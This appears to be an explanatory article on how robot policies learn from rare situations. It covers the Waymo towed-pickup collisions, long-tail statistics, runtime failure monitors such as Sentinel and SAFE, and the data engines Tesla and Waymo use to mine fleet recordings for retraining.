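# How robots learn from rare situations: detecting edge cases, simulating them and retraining

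## Why rare situations are hard for robots to learn

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns its behaviour from data instead of following the rules engineers once wrote for every movement. A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into actions. Policies now control taxis and robot arms. Much of the work engineers do to make policies dependable is finding situations that the training data hardly cover, reproducing them and retraining the policy on them.

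One such situation arose in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless car from the robotaxi company Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions the whole time, and both cars hit the pickup because their software wrongly predicted where it would go.

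Each car's approach is a rollout, which is one recorded attempt at a task by a policy, on the road or in simulation. Both rollouts ended the same way. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they all share any weakness in it.

Engineers have two main ways of producing a policy. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded human actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains it to output what the human did at each moment. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Both methods have too few examples of backwards pickup trucks. If no driver in the recordings ever followed one, the policy has no response to copy, and if the simulator contains none, the policy can't learn about them by trial and error.

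### Rare, hard and novel

An edge case is a situation that a robot rarely meets and that its policy may handle badly. Some researchers define the term by the training data instead. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman counts anything under-represented in that data, however common it is on the road. He accepts that, by this definition, a car with no equipment fault has met an edge case whenever it makes a mistake. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, also start from the training data, because lists of difficult examples never end. Such definitions are useful, but they make it awkward to ask which unusual situations a policy actually fails in, so it helps to separate three properties: rare (seldom met), hard (the policy fails) and novel (unlike the training data).

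Tasks that are rare in a robot's training data are not always the hardest for it to learn. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a compact vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, to control a simulated arm on ten household tasks. One training set held 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task, while the other ranged from 46 demonstrations of one task down to five of another. With the uneven set, the arm put ketchup in a basket 56.7% of the time after only 15 demonstrations, the same success rate as on the task with 46. Putting a wine bottle on a rack was neither rare nor new to the arm trained on the fuller set, which had 38 demonstrations of it, but the arm succeeded only 11.1% of the time.

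A situation can be new to a robot without being difficult or rare. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a road sign that requires stopping but has a design missing from the training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops and no harm follows. The sign might even be common, standing at every other junction in a country where the fleet has just arrived. Failure alarms have to allow for this, because an alarm based on unfamiliarity alone would go off during attempts that succeed. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore predicts a failure only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions also vary widely. It still predicted 91% of failures.

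Roboticists call a novel input out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data that trained the policy. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term. They distinguish a change in conditions, such as when a delivery drone trained by day flies at night, from a gap in a model's competence, which can exist even when conditions stay the same. Even a sample drawn from exactly the world where the robot will work may contain very few examples of a rare input. Koopman compares this to studying a million lottery tickets, which will almost certainly not include the grand prize winner even though the lottery has one. He also points out that familiar things can combine into a new situation. Any respectable data set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a road worker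 holding a stop sign on a pole calls for different driving from a pedestrian leaning on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The Phoenix pickup seems to be a similar case, with ordinary vehicles in an odd arrangement.

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. To measure it, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, used automatic rules and an AI model to search 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for things like construction zones, furniture on the road and vehicles cutting in. The search flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The cutoff for the tail is partly a convention. In the driving data set in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), conditions are ranked by frequency, and those beyond the most common 80% count as tail. Daytime scenes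 make up 88% of that data set, so even driving at night counts as long tail.

### What averaging does to a rare case

Training changes the numbers inside a network so as to lower an average. For imitation learning, in the notation of Zhu and colleagues, lightly simplified, the quantity is

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ℓ(π_θ(oₜ, L), aₜ) ]

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, oₜ is what the robot senses at time t, L is the instruction, and aₜ is the action the human took. ℓ penalizes the difference between the policy's action and the human's, and E is the average over all demonstrations.

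Standard training losses give every sample equal weight, so a situation contributes to the average in proportion to its share of the samples. Suppose a rare situation makes up one in a million samples, and the loss is 1 when the policy gets it entirely wrong and 0.1 in ordinary driving. Eliminating the rare failure lowers the average loss by 0.000001. Reducing the ordinary loss by 0.001% lowers it by the same amount. The two improvements count equally in training, even if the rare failure is the one that kills someone. Safety engineers calculate risk as exposure times severity. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the average accounts for exposure, but severity has to be added separately, through extra weights or extra samples.

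Reinforcement learning also maximises an average, in this case of reward, and the same trade-off appears on a larger scale. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot trained on ten chores at once to get the best average score. Training may sacrifice floor sweeping because the gains in loading dishwashers outweigh the loss, and the robot may then go to a home whose owner mostly wants the floor swept.

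Rare situations are hard to learn partly because they make up a small share of the loss and partly because the gradient estimate is noisy. Liu and Feng (2022) analyze this noise in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At each training step, the program computes the direction in which each sample in a batch should move the parameters, then averages these directions to estimate the gradient. X is one sample's contribution to this average, and μ is the true mean of X. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving adds only random scatter with mean zero to the safety gradient, and that all the information comes from critical events, which make up a share ρ of the samples. Under these assumptions, the plain average of X and an average that counts each ordinary sample as zero both give the right answer in the long run. The plain average has a per-sample variance of E[X²] − μ². If X² is typically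 the same size in critical and ordinary events, the second average has a per-sample variance of ρE[X²] − μ², which is smaller by a factor of at least 1/ρ.

If ρ is one in a million, ordinary samples inflate the variance at least a millionfold, and the plain average needs about a million times as many samples for the same precision. This factor is better treated as an indication than as a constant, because the equal-size assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The argument holds for both imitation and reinforcement learning, because X can come from a loss or a reward. The gradient also depends on near misses that the car handled well, so keeping only the crashes does not solve the problem, and somebody has to decide which moments qualify.

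Repeating rare samples so that the policy sees them more often than they occur did little for the robot arm. (Importance sampling also shows rare samples more often, but corrects for the distortion.) Zhu and colleagues drew each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of demonstrations and a smaller q evens out the differences. At q = 0.25, the task with the most demonstrations came up 1.7 times as often as the task with the fewest, compared with 9.2 times under the raw counts. Average success rose from 26.5% to 27.1%. At q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, it fell to 25.1%. Repeating the same five demonstrations gives the policy no new bottle positions to learn from.

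The fuller set had 47 demonstrations of putting a bowl on a cabinet, and the lopsided set had eight. With the lopsided set, success on that task fell from 52.2% to zero, and the share of attempts in which the arm did not get close to the bowl rose from 10% to 93%. The scarcity of that one task probably does not explain the whole drop, because the lopsided set was also much smaller overall, with 154 demonstrations against 435. Success also fell on the task that kept all 46 of its demonstrations, from 78.9% to 56.7%. An imbalance of nine to one is also very mild compared with one in a million.

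### How many miles it takes to meet a rare event

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and a certain event never happens. If the event's true rate is p per mile, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials with no event. Ten million miles without the event are therefore still consistent with it happening about once every 3.3 million miles.

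*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. If the fleet's rate equals the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

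Fleets have grown since. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, an event that happens once in ten million miles occurs every five weeks on average. If long-tail situations make up 0.03% of those miles, as they did in Waymo's logs, a week's driving would include about 600 miles of them. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported about 50 million miles a quarter, or nearly four million a week, which would shorten the average interval between such events to less than three weeks. A single test car driving round the clock at RAND's pace covers 219,000 miles a year and would encounter such an event about once every 46 years.

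Even the fleet gets few examples, since one event every five weeks is only about ten a year. The events are also irregularly spaced. If they occur independently, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in a given five weeks, and the fleet must drive 30 million miles without an event, which takes fifteen weeks, to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million miles. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because the two Phoenix collisions happened minutes apart when both cars encountered the same tow truck.

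### The loop from failure to new policy

Developers see only a few rare failures at a time, so they try to learn as much as they can from each one. They work in a loop of seven steps, any of which can go wrong.

1. Notice the failure. A policy can fail smoothly, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes, so that nothing in its movements looks amiss.
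2. Record what happened. Storage on a robot is limited, and one that saves data only after an accident loses the many errors that happened to do no harm.
3. Diagnose the cause. Quite different causes can produce the same wrong output, so engineers may end up curing the wrong one.
4. Obtain the right behaviour. Perhaps nobody has ever demonstrated it, or there are several acceptable answers; Xu and colleagues point out that leaving the road a little can be reasonable in an emergency.
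5. Train on it. The new data may fail to shift the old behaviour, which Koopman warns of, or may damage skills the policy already had (catastrophic forgetting).
6. Test the new policy. A good average over many easy cases can hide failure on the few difficult ones.
7. Release it. The update may bring a regression, a behaviour that worked before the change and fails after it, into every vehicle in the fleet.

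After the collisions in Phoenix, Waymo took about a month to update its entire fleet. It began sending out a fix on 20 December 2023, nine days after the collisions, and had finished by 12 January. Its notice describes the fix only as a software update, so it is unclear whether retraining was involved.

The total benefit of such repairs depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing then reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The same billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of them, and after those are fixed the car still meets a surprise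 every 1.01 million miles. This calculation assumes that each fix works only for the kind of surprise that prompted it. A policy that learned from one towed pickup to handle other vehicles at odd angles would do better, but only experiments can show how far such learning carries over.

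## Noticing that a policy is failing: the Sentinel monitor

A policy can be retrained on a failure only if someone or something notices it. A person can watch one robot arm in a laboratory but not a whole fleet, so researchers build runtime monitors, programs that run alongside a policy and raise an alarm when a rollout is going badly. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a monitor called Sentinel, which Agia presents again in the 2026 dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. Sentinel needs some successful rollouts and a description of the task in words, but no examples of failure, which is useful when the failures have hardly ever happened.

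Sentinel has two detectors, and an alarm from either stops the robot. One checks for erratic behaviour, in which the robot jitters or switches between plans and may knock things over. The other checks for smooth failures, such as stalling or drifting away from the task.

### STAC: comparing overlapping plans

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a sequence of actions. Such a policy can respond to the same camera image with different but equally good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so a changed plan doesn't prove that the policy is failing. Sentinel's detector for erratic behaviour, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), therefore compares distributions of plans rather than single plans.

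At each decision the policy plans h actions, and the robot carries out the first k of them before the policy plans again. In most of the tests h was 16 and k was 4, so the last 12 actions of one plan covered the same moments as the first 12 of the next. STAC samples a batch of 32 or 256 plans at each decision and measures how far successive batches disagree about the moments they share. Its score is the running total of these disagreements:

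η_t = Σᵢ D̂(π̄_{ik}, π̃_{(i+1)k}), summed over i = 0, …, j − 1, with t = jk

Here π̄_{ik} is the distribution of the shared actions as planned at time ik, π̃_{(i+1)k} is the distribution of the same actions as planned k steps later, D̂ is an estimate of the distance between the two, and j is the number of comparisons so far. One of the distances that Agia and colleagues used is the maximum mean discrepancy:

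D̂ = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)], where κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β)

The plans a and a′ come from the earlier batch, and b and b′ from the later one. κ is close to 1 for two nearly identical plans and close to 0 for two very different ones. β sets how quickly κ falls as the plans become less alike. If half the plans go left and half go right in both batches, the terms cancel and the distance is about zero. If every earlier plan goes left and every later plan goes right, the distance is close to 2.

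Agia and colleagues expect this score to track failure because a plan contains an implicit forecast of what the robot will encounter next. In familiar conditions, the forecast comes true and the new plan continues the old one. Adding up the distances also reveals mild jitter that lasts the whole attempt. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, STAC was the only method to exceed 90% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

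### Setting the threshold from successes alone

STAC raises an alarm when η_t passes a threshold γ. Agia and colleagues choose γ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to set a threshold with a known error rate. They run the policy in conditions where it works, keep M successful rollouts and compute the final score of each. The score of a new success from the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 scores. If γ is the r-th smallest of the M old scores, the chance that the new one exceeds it is therefore at most (M + 1 − r)/(M + 1). With 50 rollouts, setting γ to the 49th smallest score keeps this chance to at most 2/51, or about 4%.

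Distances are never negative, so the running total never falls, and a rollout that ends below γ was below it all along. The limit thus covers a false alarm at any moment:

P(η_t > γ at some time t in a successful rollout) ≤ δ

Agia and colleagues set δ, the tolerated rate of false alarms, to 5%. They calibrated on 50 rollouts for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot. Ten are too few for a 5% limit, because even setting the alarm threshold at the highest of ten scores only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. The guarantee also holds only for successes in the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. It sets no minimum on the share of failures caught, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Guaranteeing detection would require failed rollouts for calibration.

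The choice of successful rollouts matters too. Agia and colleagues excluded those with a lot of jitter so that the monitor wouldn't treat jitter as normal. They also tried calibrating on the human demonstrations used to train the policy, which would have avoided collecting new rollouts, but false alarms rose significantly. A policy's small errors take it to positions that the demonstrators never visited, so its ordinary behaviour looks unusual compared with theirs.

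### The vision-language model and the combined results

If a policy plans consistently but drops a cloth in the wrong place, its STAC score stays low. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video of the attempt, at about one frame a second, along with the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit. The prompt tells the model to write questions about the movement, answer them and then choose between "ok" and "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is fast enough to catch a stalled arm but too slow to stop one that is about to hit something.

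Agia and colleagues tested the full monitor on two simulated tasks, in which a pair of mobile arms closed a box with three lids or covered an object with a cloth. They provoked failures by changing the size of the box or moving the object beyond the range in the training data. They also tested the monitor on a real robot that had to push a chair under a table, using ten successful and ten failed rollouts. Each cell in the table below gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes that set off a false alarm.

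| Task | STAC alone | Vision-language model alone | Sentinel (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, mostly smooth failures | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object, smooth failures | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

STAC was nearly useless on the cloth task, where the policy tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the object. The vision-language model did much better, but finding a suitable one took some searching. GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95% of the successful cloth attempts, so the figures in the table come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a majority vote over three prompts. Both models date from 2024, and Agia and colleagues expected later ones to do better.

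A comparison method that measured how unfamiliar the camera view looked caught every failure on boxes of unfamiliar size, but it also raised an alarm on every success. STAC raised an alarm on 7% of those successes.

The chair result is encouraging but rests on few trials, and a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch ten out of ten 5% of the time. Elapsed time may also make STAC look slightly better than it is, because a failed attempt runs until the time limit while a successful one can stop early, which gives the running total more time to grow in failures.

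### Learning from failures, and from wrong predictions

The detector in *SAFE* (2025) does learn from failed rollouts. It is meant for vision-language-action models, which may receive instructions for tasks that nobody has calibrated a monitor on. Just before such a model outputs an action, it computes a long list of numbers called its internal features. In some simulated tests, the features of failing rollouts clustered in one region regardless of the task. A small network turns the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up over the rollout. Training the detector takes less than a minute and requires only one success-or-failure label per rollout.

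For the real-robot test in *SAFE*, researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They trained the detector on ten tasks, held out three, and repeated this with five different splits. They then measured how often the detector scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, where guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 86.8% on the tasks it had trained on and 64.2% on the held-out tasks. In simulation the drop was much smaller, from 81.4% to 78.0% on average. The real tasks were more varied, so their failures may have had less in common.

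A version of STAC that samples one plan per decision scored 45.2% and 38.0% on the same robot, which is worse than guessing. This comparison puts STAC at a disadvantage because it is designed to sample many plans, but large models are slow at sampling that many. The model on this robot took 2.2 times as long to sample ten plans as to sample one.

New tasks also weaken the conformal guarantee. When the researchers set the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to unfamiliar ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. The number of failures needed is another difficulty. If a policy fails once in 1,000 rollouts, collecting 30 failures takes about 30,000 rollouts.

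Another signal comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next, given its actions. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, train one together with the policy by reinforcement learning. While the robot runs, the world model predicts each sensor variable x over the next n = 15 steps, and the monitor computes the average error:

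e_t = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|, summed over i = 1, …, n

It averages this over all the variables and does the same calculation for the reward. When either error is more than three standard deviations from its running mean, retraining starts automatically.

Domberg and Schildbach first halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated two-legged walker. The walker kept falling and the error rose, but within 10,000 steps of retraining (about two minutes of simulated time) it was walking almost as well as before. They then cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third. Its gait steadied after four minutes on average, although one run never settled and the program stopped it.

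The third test used a physical one-tenth-scale car that had learned to drive in simulation. On the real track, the prediction error rose sharply at once, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. After about eight minutes of retraining it drove stably, and after roughly 40,000 steps, a little over half an hour, it earned as much reward as in simulation. Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels. It began to spin out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, yet the average observation error barely changed. The error in the car's turning rate had jumped, but averaging it with the errors in the other variables hid the increase.

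All these changes were lasting, so the robot had thousands of steps of new experience to learn from, whereas a rare event on the road is over in seconds. Prediction error would probably have risen in the Phoenix collisions, because the towed pickup did not go where Waymo's software expected, but one brief encounter provides very little data for retraining. The method also leaves all experience from before the change out of retraining, so that outdated habits do not linger. This suits a permanent change, such as the socks on the car, but a robot that has met a single oddity and will go back to ordinary work risks catastrophic forgetting. Domberg and Schildbach also warn that the robot has to repeat a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it.

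### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

Laboratory tests are full of failures. Half of the chair rollouts failed, and Sentinel's 11 alarms included ten correct ones. In ordinary operation, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often rollouts actually fail:

share correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of rollouts that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the share of successes that set off a false alarm. If p = 1%, d = 95% and f = 5%, then in 10,000 rollouts the detector catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. This share falls as the policy improves. If p is 0.1%, the same number of rollouts produces about 9.5 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so about 2% are correct.

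This matters more when alarms determine the training data. If the policy fails once in 1,000 rollouts and people supply a corrected demonstration for every alarm, about 53 of every 54 demonstrations cover something the policy had already done successfully. A program that trains the policy away from whatever it did before each alarm would discourage good behaviour 98% of the time. The false alarms also fill the training set with one peculiar kind of rollout, because they are successes the detector flagged as unusual rather than a random sample of successes. Domberg and Schildbach's system is exposed to this problem because nobody checks an alarm before retraining begins, and they report no false-alarm rate for it.

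Missed failures also distort the training data. If STAC alone had selected that data for the cloth task, 88% of the failures would have been left out. The retrained policy might then have raised fewer alarms while dropping the cloth just as often.

Alarms are much more useful as a first filter for human reviewers. If one rollout in 100 fails, a reviewer who watches only flagged rollouts finds about one failure for every six watched, instead of one for every 100. If one in 1,000 fails, the reviewer finds about one for every 54, instead of one for every 1,000. Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's driving logs this way.

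Engineers can also raise the alarm threshold, though this usually lets more failures through. If one rollout in 1,000 fails and the detector still catches 95% of failures, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction takes about 1,000 successful calibration rollouts, whereas only 50 or 10 were used for Sentinel.

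Requiring two detectors to agree is another way to cut false alarms. If two detectors with the rates above made their errors independently, 78% of their joint alarms would be correct at a failure rate of one in 100, and 27% at one in 1,000. This method suits Sentinel poorly because its two detectors are good at catching different failures. On the cloth task, STAC by itself caught only 12% of failures, so joint alarms could have caught at most that share.

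### Correcting the robot without retraining it

An alarm can also trigger an immediate correction. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a policy, briefly takes over when progress stops, and then returns control. The system does not change the policy, so it works even when the policy's owner does not release the network's parameters.

The monitor estimates how close the policy is to finishing. Crosby and colleagues train it on 200 rollouts per task, labelled only as successes or failures, using the rule

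V(s) = (1 − c) + c·min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, c is a discount factor below 1, and ℓ is −1 at the goal and +1 everywhere else. In a rollout that never reaches the goal, V stays at +1. In a successful one it falls towards −1 as the goal approaches. A high value therefore means trouble, except in the first three seconds or so, when even good attempts score high and the threshold is set leniently. After an alarm, a planner tries out variations on the policy's own plan in a small world model. It picks the variation with the lowest predicted values, carries out its first few actions and lets the policy continue.

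Crosby and colleagues tested this on ten simulated kitchen tasks, shifting the arm and the objects at the start to make the tasks harder. They ran 300 pairs of trials per task, with and without the monitor, and fixed the random numbers so that the two trials in a pair were identical until the first alarm. With the monitor, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The monitor raised an alarm in 94% of the trials that would have failed without intervention and in 16% of those that would have succeeded. Interventions turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures.

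Whether the monitor helps also depends on how often the policy fails. The system rescued about 45% of the failures and spoiled about 4.7% of the successes. If those rates stayed fixed, intervening would do more harm than good for any policy that fails in fewer than about 9% of its rollouts. They probably would not stay fixed, because the monitor intervened less often when the policy was better. The policy succeeded at turning on a stove 98% of the time, and on that task the monitor intervened in only five of 300 trials, rescuing one and spoiling none. That is reassuring, but 300 trials provide little evidence about a policy that fails once in 1,000.

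On four of the tasks, Crosby and colleagues also retrained the policy on its own successful rollouts, adjusting all 3.3 billion of its parameters. Retraining raised average success from 65.2% to 78.2%, and intervening without retraining raised it to 80.9%. Retraining did better on putting a bowl inside a drawer (75.3% versus 67.0%) because the world model predicted that task poorly. Unlike retraining, intervention leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy makes the same mistake next time and needs another intervention.

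A real robot arm that had to open a lunchbox with a cloth lid succeeded in 40% of 120 attempts without the monitor and 60% of 50 attempts with it. The monitor raised no alarm in 16 of the 50, and all of those succeeded. It raised an alarm in the other 34, of which 14 succeeded. The monitor therefore flagged all 20 failed attempts, which failed because the robot didn't find a correction that worked.

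### Failures in ordinary-looking scenes

One of the kitchen tasks was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy often opened the top drawer instead, and in one recorded case it then put a bowl inside, which was a different task. The scene was ordinary and the arm moved competently. An alarm based on unfamiliar images would not go off, and one based on inconsistent plans probably wouldn't either. The monitor described earlier requires both an unfamiliar view and widely varying actions, so it would miss this failure too.

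Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *PATCH* that signals like these can both raise false alarms and miss real problems. They used 400 short windows from real rollouts of two arms folding a towel and placing a cup on a rack. Some windows contained harmless clutter or a hand passing briefly through the scene, and others contained an obstacle that stayed in the arm's path. A monitor that compared whole images with its training data often raised alarms on the harmless changes. One that relied on the policy's confidence in its actions rarely did, but it missed many of the real obstacles. Their proposed monitor checks only the region the arm is about to move through and ignores changes caused by the arm itself. This reduces false alarms from clutter, but the monitor would still miss a wrong drawer, since no foreign object is in the way.

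Crosby and colleagues' monitor did react to the wrong drawer, because it had learned from labelled outcomes what progress on that task looks like. With its help, success on the task rose from 66.7% to 93.7%. Sentinel's vision-language model has a similar advantage because it receives a description of the task. Both methods require someone to specify beforehand what counts as success, which is easy for a drawer task but much harder for driving in traffic.

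## Finding rare moments in fleet recordings: Tesla's data engine

Nobody sorts ordinary driving into successes and failures, so a company with a large fleet has to search its recordings for moments worth training on. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, estimates that the company's cars can produce 500 years of driving, or 4.4 million hours, a day. Most of it is uneventful. Elluswamy says that collecting everything and filtering it afterwards would be a tremendous waste, so Tesla decides beforehand what counts as interesting. It then finds such moments, labels them and retrains on them, a procedure it calls the data engine.

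### Triggers and shadow mode

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the data engine at a computer vision conference in June 2021. Tesla had begun selling cars without radar, so a neural network had to judge the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from eight cameras alone. To find clips that would improve this network, engineers wrote triggers, rules that mark a stretch of driving for collection. Some triggers responded to contradictions, such as mismatched detections between two cameras or between the cameras and the radar. Others responded to scenes the engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports 221 triggers, and TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that the team took four months to develop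 them.

The team also ran each new network in shadow mode, where it makes predictions from the live camera images in a customer's car but does not control the car. Software compares these predictions with those of the network already in use, the radar data and the driver's actions, and logs any disagreements. Engineers can thus test a new network on real roads without its mistakes hurting anyone.

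According to Dynamically Typed, engineers installed a network in shadow mode, watched its predictions and adjusted the triggers. They turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the training set and retrained the network. They completed this loop seven times. The final training set held one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects and took up 1.5 petabytes.

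One million clips last about 2,800 hours, which the 2026 fleet drives in less than a minute. Each clip took up about 1.5 gigabytes. At that size, a full day of the fleet's driving would come to 2.4 billion gigabytes, so recordings have to be selected in the car before upload. A Tesla patent application quoted by the news site Electrek describes one way to do this. A small classifier takes intermediate results from the main network, which is already processing the camera images, and scores them for something the engineers want, such as a tyre lying in the road. The score helps determine whether the car sends the recording.

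### One trigger through a full round

Early versions of the camera network lost track of the vehicle ahead when a truck dumped snow across the view. The training set had too few clips like this, so Tesla's engineers had the fleet collect scenes of things falling off other vehicles.

The clips then needed labels saying where the hidden vehicle was at each moment. A single white frame doesn't show this, but the clip also includes the seconds before and after. Suppose the vehicle is 30 metres ahead when the snow hides it and 34 metres ahead when it reappears two seconds later. If its speed relative to the car was steady, it was 32 metres ahead halfway through. The network in the car has to estimate this distance from past frames alone, whereas the labelling software can also use later ones. Tesla's patent *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* covers the general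 idea of finding the correct answer for one moment from several moments in a recording.

Labelling after the fact also let Tesla use networks too large and slow to run in a car, check their labels against radar readings and have people correct mistakes. This system labelled 10,000 of the falling-snow and debris clips in a week, a job that Tesla's engineers estimated would have taken several months by hand. They added the clips to the training set and retrained the car's network, and the new version kept track of vehicles through the snow. Tesla repeated the process for about 200 conditions.

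TechTalks describes videos from Karpathy's talk in which the network follows vehicles through snow, dust and debris. The company chose these videos, so they can't show how often the network still fails. Karpathy also didn't say how much human correction the labels needed, which matters because hindsight doesn't help label an object that the labelling networks don't recognise in any frame.

### Waymo's search for rare objects

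Most of Tesla's triggers began with a person naming a problem. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, tried to find unusual objects without naming them. They worked at Waymo on a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around vehicles using lidar, a laser scanner. Counting labels doesn't reveal odd vehicles, because a flatbed trailer and a family car are both labelled "vehicle". Jiang and colleagues instead gave each detected object a rareness score:

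r = −log p(x), where log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Here x is the detector's internal summary of an object, a list of numbers, and p(x) is the density of objects with similar numbers. A second network, called a normalizing flow, maps x to a point z. Training adjusts the flow so that these points follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. The last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x. If x were a single number and the flow doubled it, so that z = 2x, the density at x would be twice the density at z. An object with few neighbours has a low density and therefore a high rareness score.

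In their other method, Jiang and colleagues trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and measured how much the copies' confidence in each object varied. Confidence may vary because the training data contained too few similar objects, which more data can fix, or because the object is distant or mostly hidden, which more data may not fix. Jiang and colleagues therefore discarded any object that was 50 metres or more away or had 200 or fewer lidar points on it.

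To compare the methods, the researchers trained a detector on 10% of the recordings in a public Waymo data set and hid the labels on the rest. Each method then chose 1,268 tracks (objects followed through a recording) for humans to label, about 3% of those remaining, and the detector labelled everything else. Average precision, in the last column, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real vehicles and reports fewer that aren't there.

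| How the tracks were chosen | Share over 7 metres in size | Average precision after retraining, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 87.3 |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% | 86.9 |
| Disagreement, minus distant and sparse objects | 24.6% | 88.6 |
| Low density | 30.6% | 88.2 |

Raw disagreement did slightly worse than choosing at random. A method that used the true labels to pick the tracks the detector handled worst also did slightly worse than random, scoring 86.5. A data engine that only collects a model's biggest errors could therefore spend its labelling budget on objects that no detector could recognize.

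The gains were greater for large vehicles, which Jiang and colleagues used as a stand-in for rare vehicles. Average precision on large vehicles was 43.6 without any chosen tracks and 57.1 with them, when a stronger automatic labeller handled the remaining tracks. Human labels on every track gave 60.2, and doubling the budget to 6% gave about 61.

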